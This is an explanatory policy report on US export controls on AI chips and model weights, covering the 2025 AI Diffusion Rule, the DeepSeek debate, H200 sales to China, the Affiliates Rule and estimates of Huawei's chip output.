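When BIS tightens chip controls on one group of countries, smugglers tend to move to another. In 2023 it extended its controls to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, partly because it feared chips would be diverted to China, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued a rule covering the whole world at once, the AI Diffusion Rule ("diffusion" means the spread of AI technology between countries). Its caps were never tested in practice because BIS told its enforcement staff in May 2025 not to apply the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence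 Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

### How the AI Diffusion Rule worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, but relaxed the requirement according to where the buyer was and where its ultimate parent company had its headquarters. Because of the headquarters test, a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia counted as Chinese.

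| Location of the buyer and its parent company | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|
| 18 close allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No licence and no cap, if the buyer certifies that it will follow the rules on resale and rental |
| Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the Gulf states | Presumption of approval up to a national cap, denial above it |
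| Macau and countries under a U.S. arms embargo, including China and Russia | Presumption of denial |

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the middle group at about 120 countries. BIS capped each at 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without counting toward its country's cap. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the agreements would align the country's export controls, technology security and clean-energy work with those of the United States.

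Companies that wanted more chips could apply for one of two kinds of trusted status. A company based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could get "universal" status, which let it build data centres in most of the world without a separate licence for each shipment. It could place no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the group. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company based anywhere except the embargoed countries and Macau could apply for "national" status, which covered one country at a time. Its allowance started at 633 million TPP, about 40,000 H100s, and rose each quarter to about 320,000 H100s in 2027. These allowances were separate from the national cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for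 Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. A country with one such company could therefore end up with 370,000 H100s, more than seven times its basic cap.

In return, the company had to meet the security standard that the U.S. government applies to its own most sensitive unclassified cloud services, and have an outside assessor certify this every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either a roving guard at all hours or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. The company had to vet its staff, remove Chinese-made advanced chips and certain networking equipment from its supply chain, report twice a year on how many chips it had and where, and open its records to BIS. An applicant for national status also had to show that it could tell whether chips had left the country. BIS suggested timing signals between the chips and a secure server nearby, since a quick reply is possible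 only over a short distance.

The rule also covered AI models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. BIS required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, and would presume denial for recipients headquartered outside the allied group. It exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open one. The control would therefore cover fewer closed models as open models improved, even if the better open models came from Chinese companies.

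Customers who use chips remotely never receive them, so BIS tied its restrictions on remote access to the model the customer would take away. Without BIS's permission, a trusted data centre could not train a model covered by the weights control for a customer headquartered outside the allied group. Buyers in allied countries had to promise to follow the same rule. BIS also told cloud providers to ask such customers whether they planned to export the finished model, and warned that the provider could be aiding a violation if nobody obtained a licence. Customers could still legally run a model on rented chips or train a less advanced one, unless another prohibition applied, such as the one on military users.

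### Restriction and governance in one rule

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), published a month before the rule, Sam Winter-Levy sorts opinion in Washington into three strategies. Supporters of control want to keep the most advanced chips and models within a small club of allies. Supporters of diffusion want to sell American technology widely before competitors establish themselves. Supporters of leverage would trade access to chips for concessions, such as security standards and a chip registry, or a foreign government's agreement to keep its distance from Huawei. The first two groups correspond roughly to hawks and sales advocates. The third overlaps with the reformers because it seeks agreements and verification, but it requires restrictions first, since a government can't bargain with access to chips that it hasn't restricted.

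The Diffusion Rule put that idea into practice by capping sales first. In January 2025 BIS had few agreements with countries in the middle group and little ability to check data centres there. The caps gave governments a reason to sign agreements and companies a reason to accept inspections. If the U.S. had waited for agreements before imposing caps, it would have had less to offer in exchange. But the caps gave the U.S. leverage only if BIS could process the applications and Washington was willing to negotiate. When BIS published the rule, the list of countries that had earned a higher cap was still empty.

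The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also gave companies more time to prepare than it had in 2022. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took legal effect at once, but companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply and to submit comments, and until January 2026 to meet the hardest security conditions. BIS explained that the industry needed time to study the new worldwide requirements and respond. A delay was also less dangerous than in 2022, since direct sales to China already required a licence and only buyers acting for China stood to gain from a few more months.

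The officials who wrote the Diffusion Rule had asked who would have to carry out each provision and how long that would take. A later control on models had no such preparation. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department told the American AI company Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed licences to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government agencies in allied countries lost access without warning.

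### Objections from four directions

People who favoured stricter control could object that the rule still sent many chips to countries they did not trust. In Winter-Levy's account, they feared that a Gulf government could steal a model from a data centre on its soil, or seize the data centre if AI became valuable enough. Trusted status allowed hundreds of thousands of chips into such places. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also found a loophole for smaller orders, since a smuggler could set up several shell companies and order up to 1,700 chips a year for each. The rule counted all purchases by one ultimate parent together, and exporters had to notify BIS before any shipment worth about 200 H100s. But buyers certified their own totals, so BIS would have needed investigators to discover that ten apparently separate companies had the same owner. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommended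 lowering the exemption to about 300 chips.

Reformers could also cite that loophole, along with the amount of new work the rule created. BIS would have had to track a separate total for each country in the middle group, audit data centres on several continents and normally decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days, a timetable it had set itself. The Biden administration had taken months to help broker one deal between Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and never reached a broader agreement with the Emirati government. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy cite that case to warn against replacing the rule with dozens of bilateral deals, which they say the Commerce and State Departments lack the capacity to negotiate. The same lack of capacity would have limited the agreements that the rule itself called for.

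The rule offended several friendly governments. India and Israel complained about being left out of the top group, which also excluded Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and much of Eastern Europe. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in it. An industry source had told Winter-Levy beforehand that national caps would work as a "trustometer", a public measure of how much Washington trusted each country. The rule did not say how a country could move up. It's hard to see what security purpose excluding Portugal served, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would have admitted the whole European Union. They also warned that if Washington also limited its closest allies' access to chips, Japan and the Netherlands might stop cooperating on chipmaking machines, where the United States needs them most.

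Industry complained mainly about lost sales. The software company Oracle wanted the United States to "flood the zone" with its products. Cloud companies build data centres near their customers to reduce delays and comply with local laws on where data must stay, so a limit of 7 per cent per country could interfere with ordinary business. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought this limit added little security beyond the 25 per cent ceiling and would have dropped it. They would have kept the country groups because they expected officials who controlled one smuggling route at a time would eventually have to return to something similar.

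### DeepSeek and the claim that the controls had failed

On 20 January 2025, a week after BIS issued the rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. R1 performed about as well as o1, a similar model from the American company OpenAI. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes American AI policy as swinging within that week from "extreme confidence to creeping self-doubt". In December, DeepSeek had reported training a model for only $5.6 million. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) says this figure challenged assumptions about what frontier AI required. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent.

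Critics of the controls thought they had backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the restrictions might be speeding up China's progress by pushing Chinese engineers to make better use of limited computing power, while broad controls cost American companies sales. The best evidence for this is DeepSeek's work on the H800, the chip whose link Nvidia had slowed. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, by the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), explains that DeepSeek's engineers assigned 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800, or 15 per cent, to managing traffic over that link. To do this, they had to program the chip at a lower level than Nvidia's standard software. The loss of those units was small compared with the threefold handicap that one expert had predicted.

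ICLE also gives the counterargument that engineers who spend months working around a slow link can't spend that time on other work, while their American competitors have no such distraction. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also saw the constraint as a hindrance. He said that money had never been the company's problem, but that the bans on advanced chips were.

The fullest defence of the controls came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written in January 2025, he accepted the reported training cost of V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, but denied that it was extraordinary. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year. V3 was about a year newer than the American models in the comparison, and he judged it weaker by enough to account for a further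 halving of the cost. On that trend, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as the American models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million to $50 million, V3 cost between a fifth and a ninth as much, which is close to the trend.

The $5.6 million also covered much less than the full cost of developing the model. Allen told a House committee that it left out hundreds of earlier experiments and the further training after the main run. Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek owned 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. By Amodei's estimate, the big American AI companies had only two or three times as many. After two years of controls, a leading Chinese company still had a large supply of advanced chips, so its success did not show that a company could do without them.

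### Why controls act with a delay

Amodei explained DeepSeek's supply by chip type. The company reportedly had a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s. Any H100s must have been smuggled, though Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls. The H800s had probably arrived before BIS restricted them in October 2023, and the H20s were still legal. Export controls stop new deliveries but don't affect chips already delivered, so DeepSeek could train V3 in November and December 2024, more than a year after the H800 ban.

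On this account, the effect should grow with time. Suppose a Chinese company has 50,000 chips and cannot buy more, while an American rival has 125,000 and doubles its stock every year. The American company starts with 2.5 times as many chips, which rises to 5 times after one year and 10 times after two. Its new chips will also be faster. For this reason, Amodei expected the gap to widen greatly with the next generation of data centres. He told Schneider in an interview that DeepSeek would need far more chips to stay near the frontier.

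Amodei went further and took DeepSeek's mixed stock of chips as a sign that the controls were working, since otherwise the company would have had only H100s. This is less convincing, because the H800 was legal only because BIS's 2022 limits were loose. The delay argument can also become an excuse, because its defenders can attribute any Chinese success to old chips. It is useful only if they predict when the old chips will no longer be enough.

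By late 2026, the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones. In January 2025, Amodei had put the lag at seven to ten months. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, says "at least several months", and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says "several months or more". These rough estimates give no clear sign that the lag had grown.

Woodward and Rogoyski report on a joint British and American government test from July 2026 that compared Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with leading closed models at breaking into computer systems.

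| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining full control through 41 known software flaws | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average for the most capable |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities, so ordinary users would not have seen the same difference. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the gap is real but narrowing.

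Anthropic cites an analysis in which the hardware gap widens, with Huawei producing 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. If China's chip supply is falling behind but its models are not, Chinese companies must be making up the difference somehow. Anthropic says they do so by obtaining American computing power through loopholes and by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping both, but smuggling, at least, was larger than Amodei had allowed for. He thought the controls could never have kept out a few tens of thousands of chips and that a million would be hard to smuggle. Even the low end of the smuggling estimate that Feith gave the Senate, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is almost six times DeepSeek's reported stock. The delay argument depends on the new supply actually stopping,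 so it may be right about chips and still fail to predict the models.

### How the speed of AI progress changes the timing

Much of the disagreement about when to restrict comes from different expectations about AI. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips to build. If China could not get those chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time, and they might use them to build still better ones, which could turn a short lead into a lasting one. On these assumptions, waiting a year for BIS to hire inspectors could lose most of the benefit of export controls.

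ICLE compares this with a slower scenario in which the most important advances take ten years or more. China would probably have its own advanced chip industry by then, and the controls would mainly have cost Nvidia revenue and encouraged its Chinese competitors. ICLE quotes the analyst Dylan Patel, who expected China to win in the long term because of the restrictions, unless AI achieved something important in the short term. Winter-Levy finds the same division between supporters of control and supporters of diffusion. Supporters of diffusion often compare AI to electricity, which took decades to spread through economies and armies, and argue that a country gains more from using such a technology widely than from having it first. They also cite Britain's attempts to keep its textile machinery secret during the Industrial Revolution, which mostly shrank the market for British companies.

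Suppose, for example, that a chip ban takes two years to hurt China, as its existing chips wear out or become outdated, and that China takes ten years to replace American chips.

- If AI becomes decisive in year three, the ban has had one year of effect, and postponing it by a year would have wasted all of it.
- If AI becomes decisive in year one, the ban comes too late either way.
- If it takes until year fifteen, the ban no longer holds China back, but the lost sales and the quarrels with allies remain. A year spent on better rules at the start would have cost almost nothing.

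The second case makes protecting model weights more urgent. A commenter on *Dario Amodei On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, objected that China could steal the first very powerful models almost at once, but granted that it might then lack the chips to run them on a competitive scale. The Diffusion Rule's security conditions for model weights addressed such theft, and BIS had given companies a year to meet the main ones.

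Forecasts of AI progress from people who sell AI deserve some suspicion. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by ICLE, noted that company heads had been saying "two years" for a while, and he added a few years to reach a date around 2030. Anthropic's date has moved a little, since its May 2026 paper expects transformative AI by 2028. But events since January 2025 have fit the faster forecasts better than the slower ones. Anthropic reported in 2026 that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical security flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. This is weaker evidence against the comparison with electricity, which concerns how quickly institutions adopt a technology. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* makes that case, arguing that Washington is preparing for a short race when the contest will be a long one over adoption.

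Even if timelines are short, the hawks' case depends on enforcement. Amodei argued for "well-enforced" controls, and if only a few years matter, a year in which smugglers defeat a ban does as much harm as a year without one. If timelines are longer, there is still a case for some controls. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst and one of the critics in ICLE's paper, would drop the ban on finished chips but tighten the one on chipmaking equipment, which would delay the day when China can do without foreign chips. Thompson also raises a risk that exists on either timeline. Chinese companies that can buy from TSMC would suffer if a war destroyed its factories in Taiwan, so the more completely Washington cuts them off, the less China has to lose by attacking.

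## 2025 to early 2026: chip sales to China reopen

President Trump's second administration began by tightening the controls on China. On 9 April 2025 officials told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, which it had designed to stay under the 2023 limits. On 14 April they said the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports* (2025) reports that officials said they were worried the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. For the quarter that ended on 27 April, Nvidia (2025) recorded $4.6 billion in H20 sales and a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and for supplies it had committed to buy.

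The block lasted about three months. What followed was a series of reversals, most of them towards more trade.

| Date | Decision | Effect on sales to Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | H20 needs a licence | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS stops enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser for some overseas subsidiaries |
| July 2025 | Administration allows H20 sales again | Looser |
| 30 September 2025 | BIS publishes the Affiliates Rule | Tighter |
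| 10 November 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | Looser |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump announces sales of the more powerful H200 | Looser |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 to case-by-case review | Looser, with conditions |
| 9 November 2026 | BIS extends the Affiliates Rule's suspension by two months | No change |

### From the H20 to the H200

The H20 was as capable in July 2025, when the administration allowed sales to China to resume, as it had been in April. As Feith pointed out to the Senate Banking Committee, the White House published an AI Action Plan that same month that called for denying foreign adversaries advanced computing power and pressing allies to match American controls.

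In October Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea and said afterwards that they had discussed China's purchases of American chips, though not Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced generation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been lobbying for months to sell more chips to China. Fortune (2025) reports that on 3 December Huang met Trump and, separately, Republican members of the Banking Committee. Five days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the U.S. government received 25 per cent of the proceeds.

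This was a far larger concession than the H20. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than six times the H20's. BIS carried out the decision on 15 January 2026 in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS no longer presumes denial if the sale meets several conditions:

- The chip's TPP is below 21,000, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, and the chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS issued the rule.
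- An independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chip's performance and security.
- The exporter certifies that American customers have enough of the chip and that production for China will not divert capacity at the world's chip factories.
- Shipments to China stay within 50 per cent of the volume made for the United States, as Asianet Newsable's *US Updates License Review For Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.
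- The Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and there are safeguards on remote access, which Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists among the strict requirements.

The chip must also be shipped from the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes denial for applications to send the same chip to China from a third country or to transfer it between companies inside China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so each chip has to go to the United States for testing before it goes to China. The government collects its share through a 25 per cent import tariff when the chip enters the United States. This route probably also avoids a legal problem, since the U.S. Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

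BIS had learned from the redesign cycle and required that the chip already be on sale in the United States in January 2026, so Nvidia cannot design a new one to score 20,999. BIS was less careful with the volume limit. The limit protects American buyers from shortages, but it rises with American demand. If American companies bought a million H200s, the limit for China would be half a million. BIS did not derive the limit from any estimate of what China could do with the chips.

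### How many H200s have reached China

No Nvidia H200 chips had arrived in China by April 2026, according to Feith. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that the group of licensed buyers was growing but deliveries were negligible. The first batches reached mainland China that summer. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and the internet company Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips by mid-August, according to a Financial Times report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

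Washington had cleared these companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, but Beijing was holding the chips back. It wanted the companies to keep most of them outside the mainland, where they would not take sales from Chinese chipmakers, and it let them ship the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026).

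Nvidia stopped shipping to China later that month. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips there in the quarter to 25 October and had no plans to send more. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says that Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke only of "national security dynamics" changing the company's market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

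By then Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, and several big internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each. If "several" means at least three, and none of the ten received many more than 10,000, between 30,000 and 100,000 had reached the mainland. The reported sales of $2.4 billion fit the top of this range, since they would cover 96,000 chips at $25,000 each. They are too low to include the Hong Kong stockpile, which would have cost $15 billion at that price. Nvidia may not yet have counted those chips as sales, or the two anonymous sources may have been wrong. Even the top of the range is small compared with the median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025.

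### The Affiliates Rule

The same bargaining with Beijing shaped a rule about who may buy. Because the Entity List covers only named organisations, a listed company could set up a subsidiary and buy through it until BIS listed that as well. The Affiliates Rule of 30 September 2025 automatically extended a listed party's restrictions to any foreign company in which it held at least 50 per cent. The rule would have covered any new Huawei subsidiary, but not Honor, which Huawei had sold outright.

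Hawks have obvious reasons to like such a rule. Reformers could see merit in it too, because a small agency no longer has to find every new subsidiary. But exporters have to find out who owns each customer instead, which can be hard in China. Crosignani and colleagues found that companies were already dropping unlisted Chinese customers out of caution, and the rule would have given them another reason to do so.

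The rule was in force for about six weeks. Beijing threatened to retaliate, and after the summit in South Korea BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025. Feith told the senators that the suspension reopened "a basic evasion pathway". It also made BIS rely on individual listings again, just as it was making fewer of them. By June 2026 new additions to the Entity List were on course for their lowest annual total in a decade.

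The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but on 5 November BIS filed a rule extending it to 10 January 2027. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives no reason for the extension, but China's commerce ministry did. On 9 November it said it would continue suspending its own export controls on 16 American organisations for two months, as the two governments had agreed in their eighth round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The ministry did the same for a separate blacklist to which it had added 11 American organisations in April 2025, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) likewise treats the American extension as part of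 the truce.

BIS also said that it had not considered the public comments on the Affiliates Rule and would take them up in a later rulemaking. A policy of restricting first and repairing afterwards depends on the repairs being made. BIS imposed the restriction, suspended it, and more than a year later had still not answered the commenters who had pointed out problems.

### The argument for selling

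The administration defended the H200 decision as good for American technology as well as trade. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". David Sacks had made the same argument for selling to the Gulf, and the administration was now applying it to China. Huang is its most persistent advocate.

In its strongest form, the argument is that a chip is useful only with the software that runs on it, and programmers write for the chips they have. As long as Chinese engineers work on Nvidia chips, they improve Nvidia's software, and the models they publish run best on Nvidia hardware wherever people download them. A ban, the argument continues, forces the same engineers to write for Huawei's chips. Huawei then gains customers, bug reports and revenue in a market of 1.4 billion people that it could not have won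 in open competition with Nvidia. Once its chips are good enough, Huawei can sell them abroad. Huang said in May 2026 that Huawei had had a record year, was "flourishing in our absence" and was already exporting its technology around the world (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*).

Sales advocates also argue that selling the H200 does the United States little harm. The chip was already a generation behind Blackwell, which stayed off limits to China, so American companies would keep the best chips. Huang also thinks China's armed forces already have more than enough computing power, in which case a ban on civilian sales would not deprive them of it. Advocates add that Nvidia's revenue from China would pay for research on its next chips.

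The argument for selling AI chips to China is that the United States is better served in its rivalry with China by keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips than by denying them the chips. This can work only if Chinese companies buy enough American chips to stay dependent on them and Beijing allows the purchases.

### Why hawks and reformers object for different reasons

Feith replies for the hawks that this argument is about the wrong market. In Feith's view, the important competition is over which country's cloud services, models and applications the rest of the world uses, and Chinese companies compete in all of those. More Nvidia chips would help them train better models, build stronger cloud platforms and sell both to third countries, so the United States could lose more customers abroad than Nvidia gained in China. Feith adds that relaxing the controls would not prevent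 Chinese self-sufficiency and would "subsidize it". Amodei, whose company sells models rather than chips, also opposes selling powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China.

The reformers' reply starts from the fact that BIS cannot track every H200 to its rack, whereas the hawks' reply would hold even if it could. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* comes closest to making the reformers' argument. The Institute, a research organisation, convened a working group on how the controls operate in practice and concluded that the new licence terms are difficult to audit and enforce once the chips are in China. A laboratory in the United States can confirm what a chip is before it leaves, but the conditions on the buyer's customers and on remote use apply afterwards, in a country where BIS has had trouble inspecting even ordinary licensed users.

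The Institute also complains that Washington has never said what end state it wants from the controls or how it would measure success. Without that, nobody can judge whether 100,000 H200s per company is too many or too few. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, made a similar criticism the day after Trump's announcement. He agreed with Huang's premise that competition with China would depend on "whose ecosystem drives adoption", but called the administration's approach "haphazard and transactional" (*Warner's Statement on Trump's Greenlighting of Nvidia H200 Chips to China*, 2025).

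A reformer could therefore accept some sales to China if officials had set out a purpose and could check the terms, while a hawk could not accept any terms that Nvidia would want. The Institute does agree with hawks that the H200 helps Chinese companies make up for their shortage of computing power in the short term.

### Does restriction speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

All three positions depend on the factual question of whether export controls push China to make its own chips sooner. If they do, the controls give the United States a few years of advantage but create a permanent competitor. If they don't, the main argument for selling chips to China is no longer persuasive.

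Allen's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), is the most careful treatment and contains evidence for both sides. Controls clearly made China want its own chips more. In April 2018 the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American technology, and Chinese leaders, including Xi, treated this as a turning point. The central government told local governments to "do everything in their power" to promote the chip industry. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its factories, and more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on it full time. YMTC did this because it feared future American controls, as no significant ones applied to it at the time.

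The YMTC case should trouble both hawks and reformers. If fear of controls is enough to set off such a campaign, a government that threatens restrictions but delays them provokes a backlash without gaining the benefits of restricting. That counts against a long public period of preparation. It also counts against the sales advocates' position, because later sales may not restore a country's trust once it has seen a supplier cut off one customer.

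Wanting self-sufficiency does not guarantee achieving it. China came to dominate solar cells and electric vehicles without American export controls on either, often with help from foreign companies. Tesla opened a factory in Shanghai and trained local suppliers until more than 95 per cent of its parts came from China, and those suppliers now serve Tesla's competitors. The Chinese company Naura is a leading domestic supplier of equipment for making both solar cells and chips, but China has done far better in solar. Allen attributes the difference mostly to the greater complexity of chipmaking equipment.

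Allen also draws on a September 2024 review of China's 2015 targets for its chip industry by Bernstein, an equity research firm. Bernstein expected China to beat its targets for designing and manufacturing chips and perhaps to miss those for equipment and materials. On Allen's reading, each segment's technical difficulty and market conditions predict China's progress better than the strictness of American controls does. The comparison covers only a few segments, and those under the tightest controls are also among the hardest technically, so it cannot fully separate the two causes, though it is still better evidence than any single company's story.

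In August 2018, a few weeks after Apple, Huawei became the second company to launch a 7-nanometre phone processor. It launched a 7-nanometre AI chip in mid-2019, and Nvidia did not sell one until 2020. Huawei designed these chips, and TSMC made them in Taiwan. U.S. rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, so it had to turn to SMIC, which was still at 7 nanometres in late 2025. SMIC had ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in April 2018 but never received it.

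The controls made Huawei more self-sufficient, in that it now relies on a Chinese factory, but they also made its chips worse than they would have been. Much of the disagreement comes from treating these two effects as the same outcome. Sales advocates who count the Chinese share of chips sold in China see the policy failing. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), Chinese-made chips already dominated that market by August 2026. Hawks who count total computing power see the same market as smaller and weaker than it would be if Nvidia were free to supply it.

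The H200 decision came closest to testing whether American restrictions were driving Beijing towards Huawei. If they were, relaxing them should have slowed the shift. Within weeks of Trump's announcement, Sacks himself said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). The Institute for Security and Technology saw no sign that the sales had altered China's plans, and in November 2026 most of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong. Advocates of sales can reply that the offer came too late, after seven years of controls had convinced Beijing that American supply was unreliable. That may well be right, but it means that the strongest argument for selling applied in 2018 and gives much less support to a decision made in 2025.

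### Huawei's output and the gap with Nvidia

The Institute for Progress estimate that Feith gave the Senate in June 2026 remains among the most recent of how many chips China can make. It measures both countries' production in B300s to compare computing power, since a simple count of chips would overstate the output of the country with weaker ones. Its range for Huawei in 2026 is 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, and the width of that range suggests how little outsiders know about Chinese factories. The analysis that Anthropic cites, which compares Huawei with Nvidia alone, gives Huawei a share at least twice as large, but on either estimate China could not replace American chips soon.

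Feith took the performance gap from the Council on Foreign Relations, which compared Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips using published data and product roadmaps. Huawei's newest chip in mid-2026, the Ascend 950PR, was still behind Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. The estimate of the present gap is fairly solid because it compares chips already on sale. The forecast of a 17-fold gap in 2027 assumes that both companies deliver what they have announced, on time. Comparing single chips also overstates Huawei's disadvantage, because a company can link many weaker chips together, though this takes more electricity and engineering. American officials made a similar mistake in 2022.

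Huang's claims that Huawei had a record year and that China has all the chips it needs conflict with the estimates, but they are not strong reasons to doubt them. A record year for Huawei's business is weak evidence of how much computing power it produced, and Chinese executives do not talk as if they had enough. In May 2025 Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, called limited computing resources "the most severe problem". In November 2026 Chinese companies still faced growing demand for computing power, according to AsiaOne. Huang's claim about China's supply also weakens his own case, since a country with all the chips it needs would not come to depend on Nvidia's.

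Nvidia's published specifications put the B300 at two to four times the speed of an H200, depending on the precision of the calculations. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is therefore roughly equivalent to 124,000 to 640,000 H200s. The reported stockpile in Hong Kong would about match the high end of that range and be nearly five times the low end. Letting it into the mainland could double the computing power that Chinese companies gain from Huawei in a year, which is why hawks fear the sales. It could also take a year's customers from Huawei, which sales advocates hope for and Beijing appears to be preventing.

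### Controls as a bargaining chip

Governments have long traded restrictions for concessions. The bargains that the Diffusion Rule offered other countries would have strengthened the controls. In the 2025 and 2026 bargains with China, by contrast, Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule and China suspended its measures against American companies. Both countries may be better off than they would be in a trade war, but BIS got no inspections and no new information about where chips go.

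Chatham House, a British research institute, objects to this in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), arguing that U.S. allies need a consistent position to follow, especially those in the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. Within about a year, the administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, relaxed controls on the H200 and put a tariff on it, while Congress pushed to tighten controls. Chatham House calls the result "the worst of both worlds" because companies and governments in those countries cannot plan for either open trade or a firm embargo.

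This is a strong objection, and the earlier history supports it. The Dutch gave up sales of chipmaking machines in 2023 partly because Washington had given up American sales first. In 2026 American officials were still asking for more restrictions, including on the Dutch and Japanese suppliers that Feith complains about. It is hard to press a Dutch company to stop serving Chinese factories on security grounds while an American company sells China the H200 and the U.S. Treasury takes a quarter of the proceeds. Chatham House does not name an ally that has refused a request or loosened its controls for this reason, so the damage remains a prediction. It may also be slow to appear, since the CoCom governments too began by asking for exceptions and took years to diverge.

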